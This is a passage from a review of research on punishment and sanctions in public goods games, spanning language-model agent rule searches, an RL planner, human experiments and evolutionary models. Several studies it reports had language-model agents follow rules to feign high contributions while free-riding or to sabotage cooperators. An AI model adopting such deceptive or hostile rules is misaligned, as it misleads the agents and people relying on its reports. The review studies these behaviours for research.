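Some of the same researchers ran a second search in a public goods game, this time with two factions. In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave three cooperators and three free-riders separate rule sets and had a language model improve each set in turn for 30 generations. The cooperators' first rules already included "Punish Free-Riders", which applied to anyone who contributed less than 10 per cent for two or more rounds. The free-riders' first rules were to contribute at most 15 per cent, avoid detection, and announce high contributions while making low ones.

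The cooperators' score rose from 0.370 to 0.777 and the free-riders' from 0.177 to 0.782, close to the maximum of 0.8 in this version of the game. Runs with multipliers of 1.2, 2.0 and 3.0 ended with nearly the same scores. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the free-riders had to learn to contribute to avoid punishment. A simpler explanation is that each faction's score rewarded use of the pool and subtracted free-riding within the faction, so the free-riders' rules would have scored better with higher contributions even if nobody had punished them. The paper doesn't print the final rules or test them without punishment, so this search adds little evidence that optimization favours punishment.

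In a more worrying variation on the experiment, the researchers changed the free-riders' objective so that their rules scored well only when the cooperators scored badly. The starting rules now told free-riders never to contribute and to punish only cooperators. Syntax errors spoiled nine of the 30 generations, but in the other 21 the cooperators' score averaged just 0.198. The researchers had written the hostile rules themselves, and the search easily kept them effective.

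In the gridworld part of the same paper, the researchers again asked for rules that would only damage the other side. When they tested each candidate twice, the search did best in generation 5 and then got steadily worse, as rules about productive work came back even though the objective gave no credit for them. When they tested each candidate five times, the attackers stayed effective for all 30 generations. Evidently, when scores are noisy, the tendencies of the language model that writes the rules can override the objective. This adds to the doubt about where the evolved punishment rule came from, because the search that produced it tested each candidate only once.

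*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) reports searches in a game called Cleanup, which includes a much harsher weapon. Ten agents collect apples, which grow only if somebody keeps a river clean. An agent that cleans loses a point, but everyone benefits. Any agent can also give up one point to fire a beam that takes 50 points from its target and removes the target from play for 25 steps. In the searches, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly rewrote the instructions, feedback and helper code for a second model, which wrote the program controlling the agents.

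When the objective was the return of the worst-off agent, all four searches found ways to share the cleaning. Three used a rota, and in the fourth all the agents switched between cleaning and collecting at the same time. One set of instructions to the second model included "NEVER use BEAM". When the objective was the group's total return, the searches settled on fixed roles, with some agents always cleaning. With Gemini 3.1 Pro writing the programs, the group's return was almost the same under both objectives (3.20 and 3.16 points a step), but the worst-off agent finished with −211 points under the group-total objective and +290 under the worst-off objective. Permanent cleaning duty imposes a large loss on the cleaners, though it isn't a punishment, because they have done nothing to provoke it. An objective that counts only the total does nothing to steer a search away from that loss.

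Gallego's result is a counterexample to the idea that a search will use any weapon it can find. It is weaker evidence about free-riders, because a single program controls all ten agents. No agent can skip its turn on the rota unless the program tells it to, so there is nobody to deter. Gallego likewise describes the task as one of coordination and scheduling. In a society of agents from different developers, each agent could decide for itself whether to clean.

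### A planner that learned to exclude people briefly

The clearest example of a search arriving at exclusion involves human players. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an artificial planner to manage a shared fund (*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, *Nature Communications*, 2025). Reinforcement learning adjusts a neural network by trial and error so that its actions earn more reward, which in this study was the total that all the players kept over the whole game.

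Four players share a fund of 200 units. Each round the planner decides how much to give each player, and each player decides how much of that to return. Returned units grow by 40 per cent, but the fund can't exceed 200, and if it falls to zero the game is effectively over. A player who keeps everything does well that round but leaves less for everybody later.

The researchers first collected several hundred games between people and trained neural networks to imitate the players, then trained the planner on these virtual players and tested it on real ones. In the first experiment, 160 groups of four played for 40 rounds, with 40 groups under each of four policies. One policy divided the fund equally, a second divided it in proportion to what each player had returned in the previous round, and a third mixed the two evenly. The fourth was the learned planner.

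Equal division usually led to collapse, because players could keep everything and still receive an equal share. Proportional division kept 60 per cent of games going to the end, but never with all four players still receiving money. Under this rule, a player who returns nothing once gets nothing the next round, so has nothing to return and stays out for good. The learned planner produced about 150 per cent more surplus than proportional division, the best of the other three. The distribution was also more equal, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2 against just under 0.4 (zero means perfect equality). The planner kept 65 per cent of games going to the end, more than half of them with all four players still receiving money.

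The planner still often excluded people who failed to return money, but typically for one to five rounds, after which it made them a generous offer to bring them back. It was stricter when the fund was low. This penalty is much milder than the permanent exclusion that the proportional rule produced by accident.

The planner's objective favored leniency because a player who is permanently excluded can't return anything. A removed player also stops contributing in the public goods game, but its designers had already decided that four players would be removed. In the fund game, the planner could set the length of each exclusion, and short exclusions earned more.

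Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that imitates the planner. It mixes equal and proportional division, giving equal division a weight of (fund ÷ 200)²². When the fund holds 180 units, only about a tenth of the allocation is shared equally, and at 100 units almost none is. In a second experiment, this rule matched the planner's surplus with less inequality. In a third, a retrained planner earned somewhat more than the simple rule but distributed it less equally. Players found the simple rule fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play under it again. But they had read a proper explanation of the simple rule and were told only the planner's goal, which may partly explain their preference.

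As in the public goods search, the available moves limited the result. The planner could only decide how much to give each player. It couldn't fine anyone, let players write contracts or pay a bonus from outside the fund, so it could respond to a player who returned nothing only by giving that player less.

A later simulation, *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Qin, Zou and Wang, 2026), found that a planner with the same kind of power can do well in larger populations. It placed individuals in a network of overlapping local funds. Cooperation fell to nearly zero when the funds were divided equally. Proportional division sustained it at about 50%, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. The learned planner raised cooperation to nearly 100%, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3. Individuals in this model can't cooperate once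 their resources fall below a minimum. Simpler rules derived from the planner protect poorly connected individuals from getting stuck below that minimum.

### How strong is the tendency?

The two searches that produced sanctions against free-riders, one for language-model agents and one for people, shared three conditions. Individual members could choose to free-ride, the rule-maker could make free-riders worse off, and doing so lowered the score little or not at all. Every search that avoided sanctions lacked at least one of these conditions. Attacks lowered the score substantially in the gridworld, traders had no way to punish, and the agents in Cleanup couldn't defect. The pattern matches what deterrence theory predicts, but five or six games are too few to test it, especially since it was identified after the results were known.

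The evidence for a drift towards severity is weaker still. One search chose the smallest punishment the game allowed and the other chose exclusions of a few rounds, although in theory a search has little reason to limit a threat that everybody obeys. The way each search was set up may explain these mild penalties. The prompt for rating the public goods rules favoured punishment that was "strategic rather than wasteful", and the planner trained on imitations of people who often defected, so its penalties were actually imposed and caused losses. A search with perfectly obedient agents and no such prompt might behave differently.

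There is no evidence either way on surveillance, because no search had to choose how closely to watch a group's members or give up anything to get the information. Players in the public goods game could already see everyone's contributions, the planner saw every return, and the programs in Cleanup had access to the full game state.

The searches above also selected among penalties that their designers had provided, and in the arms race the designers had written the first punishment rule. *In Search of Machine Normativity*, a 2026 paper on norms in language models, makes a similar criticism of multi-agent experiments, noting that the experimenter supplies both the structure of the world and the agents' goal.

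On this evidence, an operator should expect a search to use a sanction that takes little to impose if free-riding is a problem and nothing better is available. How often it would do so when something better is available is unknown. To find out, researchers would need to run perhaps twenty independent searches, with several writer models, in a game where punishment, rewards and automatic collection could all reach the same score, and count how many resulted in punishment.

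## Do agents and people choose sanctions when they write their own rules?

If agents would vote for a punishment rule they have to live under, a search that invents one hardly overrides them, and if they would refuse it, that is at least a warning. In experiments by Niranjani and colleagues, none of the 30 groups of agents that wrote their own rules adopted one telling members to punish one another. The researchers conclude that a self-governing group is reluctant to sanction its own members, but their data support a narrower claim.

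### Rules by majority vote

Each group started with no rules. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two amendments, and an amendment passed if more agents voted for it than against. This gave the gridworld groups eight rounds of voting and the other groups four. The software includes a phase in which agents debate the proposals before voting, but the researchers switched it off.

The written rules these agents voted for included penalties, monitoring and exclusion. In the gridworld group with the highest score, every agent owed two "contribution points" every five turns. An agent that fell short lost 5 per cent of its resource share for the next cycle, and after a first shortfall it was also assigned a more productive agent as a mentor. The best trading group had harsher rules. After three warnings in a row for contributing too little, a trader went on a "performance improvement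 plan" and faced elimination at the Overseer's next review unless it completed the plan. Traders also had to share advice every round, and this advice was to be logged and reviewed.

In the appendix's classification of the adopted rules, administered penalties appear in 29 of the 30 runs, minimum contributions in 27 and redistribution in 15. However, the accompanying text gives the figure for penalties as roughly half. The one group without penalties played the public goods game and scored 0.371, about average for self-governing groups in that game.

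These counts are rough because the researchers matched keywords. One rule they class as a penalty only collects what a player should have contributed. The counts also cover only rules that passed, so an agent may have proposed peer punishment and lost the vote. The evidence is also weaker than 30 runs would suggest, because only the public goods game had a move designed for punishing.

The agents never adopted a rule requiring members to spend their own resources on hurting someone. Reluctance to sanction is hard to reconcile with their threats to eliminate each other. They may have expected the Overseer or the software to carry out such penalties, though neither could. If the penalties had worked as written, they would have been the better choice for members, because they would have deterred free-riding without using anyone's resources, and no agent could have left the punishing to others.

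The prompts also differed. The search prompt listed the punishment move and the scoring formula, while the prompt for proposing amendments contained neither. Agents had read about the punishment move in the game's instructions. The amendment prompt contained the current rules, a summary of results, the agent's total contributions and a question about which patterns explained any eliminations. The mention of contributions may explain why the trading group required 0.5 "contribution units" a round in a game that has no such units.

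Swapping the prompts would be a fair test. If voters adopted peer punishment after reading about the punishment move and the score, the difference would come from what they had been told. The search would still have the advantage of trying out each candidate before keeping it.

### People who could move, and people who could vote

Experimenters have offered people similar choices, but the experimenters designed the sanctions and people only chose whether to accept them. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) reports an experiment by Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach in which 84 people played a public goods game for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, everyone chose one of two groups, and members of both had 20 units to contribute or keep. In one group, members could then spend tokens on each other, and each token either took 3 units from its target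 or gave the target 1.

Only 37 per cent of participants chose the group with sanctions in the first round, and they earned less, 38.1 units on average against 44.4 in the other group. But some of them, about 13 per cent of all participants, contributed a lot and punished those who didn't. From the fifth round on, a high contributor in the sanctioning group earned more than a free-rider in the other group, and more and more people moved. By the last round, 93 per cent were in the sanctioning group and contributed 19.4 of their 20 units on average, while those who had stayed out contributed nothing.

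About 63 per cent of participants always punished somebody as soon as they moved in, although they would have earned more by leaving punishment to others. As cooperation spread, more people shared the cost of punishing fewer free-riders, so by the end punishers' earnings were less than 2 per cent below those of other high contributors.

Some of the early reluctance seems to have come from not knowing how things would turn out. When Gürerk showed new participants the results of earlier groups, they were more willing to join a group with punishment and reached full cooperation sooner. In a group that could only reward its members, contributions started fairly high but fell to low levels.

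Someone who moves to a group with sanctions accepts them only for themselves, whereas a vote also binds the people who lost it. In *Can Endogenously Chosen Institutions Mitigate the Free-Rider Problem and Reduce Perverse Punishment?*, Ertan, Page and Putterman (2005) had 40 groups of four students vote on who could be punished. The students voted separately on whether to allow punishment of members who contributed less than the group's average, exactly the average, or more. Each group voted three or five times over 30 rounds, and a tie counted as a no.

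| What the group allowed | Group votes |
|---|---|
| Punishing below-average contributors only | 98 |
| No punishment | 56 |
| Punishing average and below-average contributors | 4 |
| Punishing average contributors only | 2 |
| Punishing above-average contributors | 0 |

In the first vote, more groups banned all punishment than allowed it. By the last vote, nearly all allowed punishment of low contributors. Groups that did so contributed more and earned more than groups that banned punishment. They also did better than groups under unrestricted punishment, which the experimenters imposed for three rounds in half of the sessions. So the limits people voted for mattered, as well as the decision to allow punishment. About 17 per cent of ballots supported allowing punishment of above-average contributors, but it never won a majority.

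People don't always come to favor sanctions after experiencing them. Other laboratory groups, whose members had no chance to build a reputation, voted heavily against sanctions, and support was lowest where sanctions had reduced earnings most. People outside the laboratory may also have better options than punishing each other at their own expense. Guala (2010) argues from ethnographic and historical evidence that the institutions people develop for themselves typically use mechanisms that need few resources and remove the burden of sanctioning. If he is right, the administered penalties that the language-model agents voted for look more like ordinary human institutions than the evolved punishment rule does.

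A sanction may also work better because people chose it. This is hard to establish, since groups that vote for a penalty may be more cooperative to begin with. In *Institutions and Behavior* (2010), Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman had people play a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player earns more by defecting, even though both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Players voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator. The software sometimes overrode the vote and decided at random whether to impose the fine, so the researchers could compare similar groups under chosen and imposed fines. The fine raised cooperation more when players had chosen it, even after the researchers adjusted for differences between those who voted for it and those who didn't.

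The same test would be easier with language-model agents. A researcher could give identical agents the same rule, tell half the groups that they had voted for it and the other half that an operator had imposed it, and compare contributions. Niranjani and colleagues' results can't show whether a rule's origin affects contributions, because the rules the agents wrote also differ in content from those the search found.

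### Language models given the same choice

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) adapted Gürerk's experiment for language models in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds, with the same 20 tokens to contribute and the same prices for reward and punishment as in the original. They could see what the others did but couldn't talk to them. Five of the nine versions tested were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One of these, o3-mini, ran at three levels of reasoning effort.

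| Players | Chose sanctions | Average contribution (of 20) | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 37% at first, 93% at the end | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | 14.3 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59% | 14.9 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 100% | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 70% | 12.6 | 0.88 |
| o1-preview | 48% | 9.2 | 0.08 |
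| o3-mini, low effort | 43% | 9.3 | 0.22 |
| o1-mini | 28% | 5.4 | 0.60 |

(The contribution for people covers only those in the sanctioning group, while the models' averages cover both groups, so the table flatters people somewhat.)

Three of the four ordinary models chose sanctions almost every time. Llama's agents rejected sanctions only about twice in 525 choices, so they showed none of the reluctance that people did. The reasoning models contributed less than the ordinary ones. o1-mini's agents contributed least, giving a quarter of their tokens or less in 69 per cent of decisions. One explained that without sanctions, contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

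The evidence that reasoning models avoid sanctions is weaker. Agents running on o3-mini chose sanctions 43 per cent of the time at low reasoning effort, 100 per cent at medium and 70 per cent at high, so more reasoning did not steadily reduce their use of sanctions. GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, often stayed out of the sanctioning group yet never free-rode. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from a single run each.

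Joining a group with sanctions doesn't show that an agent prefers punishment either. Every model gave more rewards than punishments, while people did the opposite. A reward in this game moves one token from one agent to another, whereas a punishment costs the pair four tokens in total. The published payoffs imply that Llama's agents each spent about one token per round on punishment and most of the other 19 available for sanctions on rewards. Agents running on o3-mini at high effort spent closer to three on punishment. They averaged 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

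These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and no one seems to have repeated the experiment with the leading models of late 2026. A related study, *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026), still takes its main results from GPT-4o-mini and three small open models. Its 12 agents rated each other after every round of a public goods game, and agents with poor ratings found it harder to get into groups. If an agent's standing fell far enough, the software excluded it from the game.

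The agents rarely used this power, and fewer than 1 per cent of them were excluded. Low contributors received worse ratings, but the ratings barely raised their contributions in the next round. Talking before each decision had a much larger effect. The researchers had designed the exclusion mechanism and set its threshold, so the agents chose whom to rate badly but did not decide whether exclusion should exist.

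### Punishing the punishers

A rule that tells everyone to punish free-riders fails if agents leave the punishing to others. One remedy is a norm of punishing those who fail to punish, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod called a metanorm. *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies* describes Axelrod's simulations, in which populations that punished only the original offence ended up full of offenders in two runs out of five, while those that also punished non-punishers kept the norm every time.

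In *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024) tried a version of this game with seven GPT-4 agents. Each agent could take a test honestly, for about 50 points, or cheat for about 30 more. The agents then saw all the scores and discussed them in turn, and a speaker could give up 20 points to take 90 from another agent. The prompts also gave each agent a level of boldness and vengefulness from one to seven.

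According to the abstract, the agents arrived at metanorms against those who don't punish cheating. The results show something close to the opposite, second-order punishment that protects cheats. In two of the ten runs with bold, vengeful agents, almost everyone cheated, and agents who punished cheating were themselves punished because the others judged that they were disrupting order. In two more runs, an honest agent punished a cheat and another cheat retaliated.

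It does show that agents can use punishment to defend a bad custom that nobody designed, but not how often they would, because the researchers had told these agents to be vengeful. In other trials, the researchers let written personalities evolve instead. One population ended up with many cheats, while two others quickly got rid of them.

### What a vote by agents can show

If six agents run on one model and read nearly the same prompt, their unanimous vote for a punishment rule may be little more informative than one agent's answer. Their votes can differ only because their situations differ or the model's answers are partly random. An operator would therefore learn more from a vote in which rich and poor players disagreed than from a unanimous one.

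The wording of the ballot matters too. Niranjani and colleagues had voters judge whether an amendment would improve "society stability and cooperation", not whether they accepted being penalised under it. Asking agents questions can also change what they do. When Muralidharan and colleagues had agents report privately, after each round, what others typically contributed and what agents ought to contribute, average contributions rose by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens out of ten, depending on the model.

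*In Search of Machine Normativity* describes a 2026 experiment by Bito and colleagues in which models went along with their peers more often when ballots carried names than when they were secret. As with the evolved punishment rule, a vote for sanctions might also come from published experiments in the model's training data.

Votes may still reveal rules that agents misunderstand or can't carry out. They may also predict which rules agents will follow, and an operator can check those predictions against what the agents then do. A vote would count as evidence of what a model favours only if the result stayed the same under different wordings, with secret ballots, and when the penalties are real. Even then, it would be evidence only about agents like the voters. An agent from another developer hasn't agreed to the rules, and neither has the customer it works for. Whether an AI agent's consent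 could carry moral weight is a separate question.

Consent usually also requires some way to refuse. People in Gürerk's experiment could leave the sanctioning group at any time, although by the end the only alternative was a group in which nobody contributed. Niranjani and colleagues' agents couldn't leave, and their votes had no power over the Overseer. The best trading group adopted a rule exempting any trader, even the lowest performer, from elimination if it had averaged at least 80 per cent of its goals over five rounds, but the software contained no such exemption. If that group's votes count as consent to its penalties, they should also count as an objection to the Overseer.

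## When does altruistic punishment evolve, and does it leave groups better off?

A rule that tells agents to punish free-riders works only if the agents will spend their own tokens on punishing. Many people punish free-riders at their own expense without any rule telling them to. The best-known evidence is an experiment that Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published in 2002.

Participants played a public goods game in groups of four, with 20 units each per round. In six rounds they could only contribute, and in six others they could also punish, paying one unit to take three from another player. The experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round so that nobody met the same person twice. So a punisher might turn a free-rider into a contributor, but only other people would benefit, as Sigmund points out in *Punish or perish*.

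Contributions fell over the rounds without punishment and rose with it. About 84 per cent of participants punished somebody at least once, and about a third did so more than five times. In roughly three-quarters of the punishments, someone who had contributed more than the group's average punished someone who had contributed less. Fehr and Gächter called this altruistic punishment, because the punishers paid for it and got nothing material back. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) reported an earlier experiment in which people punished free-riders more heavily the further the free-riders' contributions fell below the group's standard.

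But average income was usually lower in the rounds with punishment than in the rounds without it, because punishing takes units from both the punisher and the punished. So it isn't obvious why people punish, or whether their groups gain from it. Guala accepts that costly punishment raises cooperation in the laboratory, but rejects the claim that it explains how people cooperate elsewhere.

### Why punishers lose ground

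Imagine a player who meets the same companions whichever strategy it uses. Let *S* be what it receives from their contributions, *c* the net cost of contributing itself, *d* the number of free-riders it meets and *m* the number of punishers. Punishing one free-rider costs the punisher *k* and the free-rider *p*. Leaving out the tokens that everyone starts with, the payoffs are:

| Strategy | Payoff |
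|---|---|
| Free-rider | *S* − *p* × *m* |
| Plain cooperator (contributes, never punishes) | *S* − *c* |
| Punisher (contributes and punishes) | *S* − *c* − *k* × *d* |

A punisher earns *k* × *d* less than a plain cooperator. The plain cooperator is called a second-order free-rider because it benefits from the cooperation that punishment produces but leaves the punishing to others. If players copy whoever earns most, or if higher earners have more offspring, punishers become rarer relative to plain cooperators as long as there are free-riders to punish.

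In the six-player game from the rule search, *c* is 7.5, *k* is 1 and *p* is 3. A lone punisher among five free-riders contributes 10 tokens, gets 2.5 back and spends 5 on punishment, so it finishes the round with −2.5 tokens. Each free-rider finishes with 9.5. Punishers therefore can't spread in a population of free-riders.

Punishers do better once they are common. Suppose each group of six is drawn at random from a large population in which nearly everyone contributes. With these payoffs, free-riding fails if more than half the population are punishers. But once the free-riders are gone, *d* is zero and punishers earn the same as plain cooperators. The share of punishers then drifts at random, and each stray free-rider gives plain cooperators a slight advantage. Eventually punishers fall below half, free-riding becomes advantageous, and cooperation collapses.

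Punishing those who fail to punish, as in Axelrod's metanorms, raises the same problem again, because doing so also puts the punisher at a disadvantage. Henrich and Boyd (2001) suggested that this regress can stop. Each further level of punishment is needed less often than the one before, so the expected disadvantage shrinks until even a weak tendency to copy the majority outweighs it. Sigmund doubted this for two reasons. Experiments up to 2007 had failed to find higher-order punishment, and copying the majority protects a habit that is already common but hinders the spread of a rare one.

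### What the proposed solutions assume

Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Peter Richerson proposed in 2003 that altruistic punishment could evolve through competition between groups. In their model, groups sometimes come into conflict, the group with more contributors usually wins, and its behaviour replaces the loser's. Many biologists had doubted that such competition could preserve costly behaviour, since free-riders gain inside every group all the time. Boyd and his colleagues noticed that a contributor's disadvantage against an unpunished free-rider stays the same however few free-riders there are, while a punisher's disadvantage against a cooperator who doesn't punish shrinks towards zero as free-riders become rare.

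In the six-player game, if one player in a hundred free-rides, a punisher meets 0.05 free-riders a round on average and so spends 0.05 tokens more than a plain cooperator. An unpunished free-rider gains 7.5 tokens over a contributor, 150 times as much. Weak competition between groups might offset the punisher's small disadvantage but not the contributor's much larger one.

This solution assumes that groups come into conflict fairly often and that people move between them slowly enough for the groups to stay different. Sigmund thought such conflict could plausibly explain the origin of courage and comradeship, but found it a less convincing explanation for the concern with fairness that people show in economic games.

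A rule search scores whole groups, so it makes groups compete with each other. Every agent in a group also reads the same rules, so no group contains agents that gain an advantage over the punishers by cooperating without punishing. A punishment rule can therefore survive a search far more easily than punishers survive among independent players. The rule would lose this protection if agents from several operators shared a market, because an operator could delete it from its own agent's instructions, save tokens, and still benefit from everyone else's punishing.

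*Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) instead assumes that players may stay out of the game and live on a modest fixed income. Sigmund describes the cycle in models like this one, crediting the idea to the political scientist James Fowler. When free-riders take over, there is nothing left to exploit, so staying out becomes the better choice and most players leave. A few contributors who then find each other earn more than those who stayed out, so contributing spreads again, sometimes with punishers among the contributors. Once punishers are common, they stay common for a long time, and the periods of free-riding in between are rare and short.

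For altruistic punishment to evolve in the model, a group of two or more cooperators must do better than non-participants, and individuals must actually be able to opt out. EvoLudo's *Via Freedom to Coercion*, a tutorial on the model, gives climate protection as an example of an enterprise that nobody can opt out of, and says that cooperation backed by punishment is less likely in such cases.

In 2010 Karl Sigmund and three colleagues compared this kind of peer punishment with a fund that members pay into in advance, like the one in Perc's model. When everybody contributes to the public good, peer punishers look the same as plain cooperators, because neither has anybody to punish. The fund has a large advantage here, because players who haven't paid into it are immediately visible and can be fined. In the model, the fund beat peer punishment when these players were fined and lost to it when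 they weren't. But members keep paying into the fund even when there is nobody to punish, so the group is more stable but earns less.

Other models change how people punish. In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, Boyd, Gintis and Bowles let players signal that they are willing to punish and act only if enough others are willing too. They also assume that punishing a free-rider takes fewer resources in total when more people join in. Punishers can then avoid heavy losses while there are too few of them to succeed, which allows punishment to spread even when it starts out rare. The agents with the evolved rule could have coordinated in a similar way, since they could exchange messages and needed at least three punishers to make free-riding unprofitable.

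Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, think that earlier models overstated how much punishers lose by punishing. In their model, punishers need to punish only some of the free-riders some of the time, players belong to several overlapping groups, and a punished free-rider may start contributing to avoid further punishment. Punishment then evolves without any competition between groups. The assumption that free-riders may change their behaviour seems the most important, because it lets punishers recover their losses. It is also worth testing in AI agents before relying on it, since a punisher recovers nothing from an agent that behaves the same after a penalty.

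### Punishment can hold almost anything in place

None of these solutions guarantees that the behaviour people enforce is worth enforcing. Boyd and Richerson made this point in their 1992 paper "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups".

This follows from the payoffs above, where free-riding fails when *p* × *m* is greater than *c*, that is, when the punishment exceeds the cost of complying. *S*, the benefit that players get from one another's contributions, appears in every row and cancels out, so it could be large, zero or negative without affecting the comparison. In the six-player game, the threat of losing 15 tokens would make agents obey even an order to destroy 10 each round. If the group also punishes those who fail to punish, the arrangement can sustain itself as long as punishers remain common.

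*Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* lists food taboos, clothing customs and female genital cutting among the practices that punishment and reputation can stabilise. They can stabilise many practices, but only some help the group, so something else has to select the helpful ones. In the theory of cultural evolution, competition between groups does this. The competition need not be violent, because people may also imitate prestigious groups or move to them.

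In a rule search, the objective determines which groups are kept. If it measures what matters, the search will tend to discard groups that enforce harmful behavior. But if it omits something, such as losses to customers outside the simulation, the threat of punishment can keep agents harming those customers while the score stays high. The agents' own incentives won't correct this later, because any agent that stops complying alone gets punished, even if all of them would be better off stopping together.

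The freedom to leave gives agents some protection. In Fowler's model, punishment can only enforce behaviour that leaves participants better off than they would be outside the group, because otherwise they would stay out. That protection depends on what agents can expect outside the group and whether they can judge it. An operator could reasonably give agents a tolerable way out as a safeguard against a badly chosen objective, though this would not protect third parties.

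### Does the group earn more?

Dreber, Rand and colleagues, in *Winners don't punish*, had 104 people in Boston play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs. After each round there was a 75 per cent chance of another, so pairs played four rounds on average. In the control sessions players could only cooperate or defect, while in the others they could also punish. Cooperating cost a player 1 unit and gave the partner 2 in one version and 3 in the other. Defecting took 1 unit from the partner. Punishing cost 1 unit and made the partner lose 4.

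The option to punish raised the share of cooperative moves from 21 to 52 per cent in the first version and from 43 to 60 per cent in the second. Average earnings did not change significantly in either. The people who punished most tended to be among the lowest earners. The five highest earners in the first version never punished, and usually answered a defection by defecting themselves.

To check whether the top earners had just been lucky in their partners, Dreber and colleagues looked only at how people responded to a defection. Those who responded with punishment still earned less. Punishing a defection left a player 2 units worse off that round than defecting in reply, but persuading the partner to cooperate just once more instead of defecting would have brought in 3 or 4 units. So punishment lost money because it seldom restored cooperation. Sometimes it set off a series of counter-punishments.

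The design put punishers at disadvantages they don't face in the usual public goods game. Punishing used up a player's move, so a punisher couldn't cooperate in the same round, and the target could hit back immediately. With only two players, no one else could share the cost of punishing. But Dreber and colleagues also reviewed earlier experiments, most of them public goods games, and found only one in which punishment had raised average earnings. They acknowledged that it might do so in longer games.

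Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton tested that possibility in the same year. They ran public goods games of 10 and 50 rounds, with and without punishment. In the 50-round games with punishment, contributions stayed high, people rarely had to punish, and groups earned clearly more than those without the option.

Whether punishment leaves the group better off depends on how long the game lasts and whether free-riders start contributing. If one player in the six-player game free-rides and the other five each punish it once, the group loses 20 tokens. If the free-rider then contributes for good, the group gains 5 tokens a round and breaks even after four rounds. If it takes three rounds of punishment to change the free-rider's behavior, breaking even takes twelve. A group that plays for ten rounds may never break even, while one that plays for 40 has ample time to do so. If free-riders don't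 change, or new ones keep arriving, the group's losses grow as the game goes on.

### A test across 360 settings

Experiments like these two differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference matters. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem by varying almost everything. Their study, which *Science* published in April 2026, recruited 7,100 people online, who made 147,618 decisions.

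The researchers described each game by 14 features. Groups had between 2 and 20 players and lasted from 1 to 30 rounds. Players could contribute any amount or had to choose between all and nothing, and their money started in their own account or in the common fund, from which they could withdraw it. Other features were the return on contributions, whether players could chat, whether they could see each other's earnings, whether they learned who had punished them and whether they knew when the game would end. The remaining five were whether punishment was available, whether reward was available, the price of using them, and how much each coin spent on punishment or reward changed the recipient's earnings.

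For each combination, the researchers compared games that differed only in whether they allowed punishment. In the first wave, they tested 320 conditions once each, chosen to cover the possibilities evenly. In the second, they tested 40 new, randomly chosen conditions, with 8 to 12 games in each.

Alsobay and colleagues compared these different games on a scale where 0 is what a group would earn if nobody contributed and 1 is what it would earn if everyone contributed everything and nobody punished. The table gives results without punishment, then with it.

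| | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 73% → 80% | 74% → 82% |
| Average earnings on the scale | 0.71 → 0.63 | 0.72 → 0.68 |
| Largest gain in earnings | 0.56 → 0.80 (+43%) | 0.63 → 0.81 (+29%) |
| Largest loss in earnings | 0.78 → 0.44 (−44%) | 0.72 → 0.40 (−44%) |

Punishment raised contributions on average in both waves, but average earnings fell, although the fall in the second wave was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A search that scored contributions would therefore tend to select punishment in most of these settings, while one that scored players' final earnings would often reject it.

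The highest and lowest of the 20 estimates probably exaggerate the true range, because the estimates are uncertain and luck will have pushed some up and others down. The gain of 43 per cent comes from the first wave, which ran each condition only once, so its estimates pool similar conditions into clusters. The largest gain in the more precise second wave was 29 per cent. By the researchers' own measure, real differences between settings account for a little over a third of the variation in the estimates, and the rest is about what chance would produce. Even so, statistical tests on the two waves together make it unlikely that the variation is all chance.

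### What made the difference

To find out which features mattered, Alsobay and colleagues trained statistical models on the first wave and used them to predict how groups with punishment would do in the second. They then scrambled one feature at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. Scrambling whether players could chat raised the best model's error by 60 per cent. Where the money started had the next largest effect, at 18 per cent, and the length of the game raised the error by 11.5 per cent.

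Punishment did better when players could talk. The experiment doesn't show why, but the researchers suggest that talking lets a group agree on what it expects and whom to punish, so that members don't all punish the same free-rider or retaliate against each other. Such talk resembles the signalling in Boyd and colleagues' model of coordinated punishment.

Several features of the game made punishment more or less beneficial depending on the other features. Longer games made punishment more beneficial only where players could chat, and the gain was smaller if they could also see each other's earnings. This seems to conflict with Gächter, Renner and Sefton's finding that groups without chat benefited from punishment in long games, but their long games had 50 rounds, while Alsobay and colleagues stopped at 30. Starting the money in the common fund made punishment more beneficial when players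 could contribute any amount but less beneficial when they had to contribute all or nothing, and nobody seems to have a good explanation for this difference.

Results under punishment were also better when rewards were available. This may be partly because a coin spent on a reward could give its recipient up to 1.5 coins, so players could create money by rewarding each other. The researchers dropped one game in which players had organised a system for doing this.

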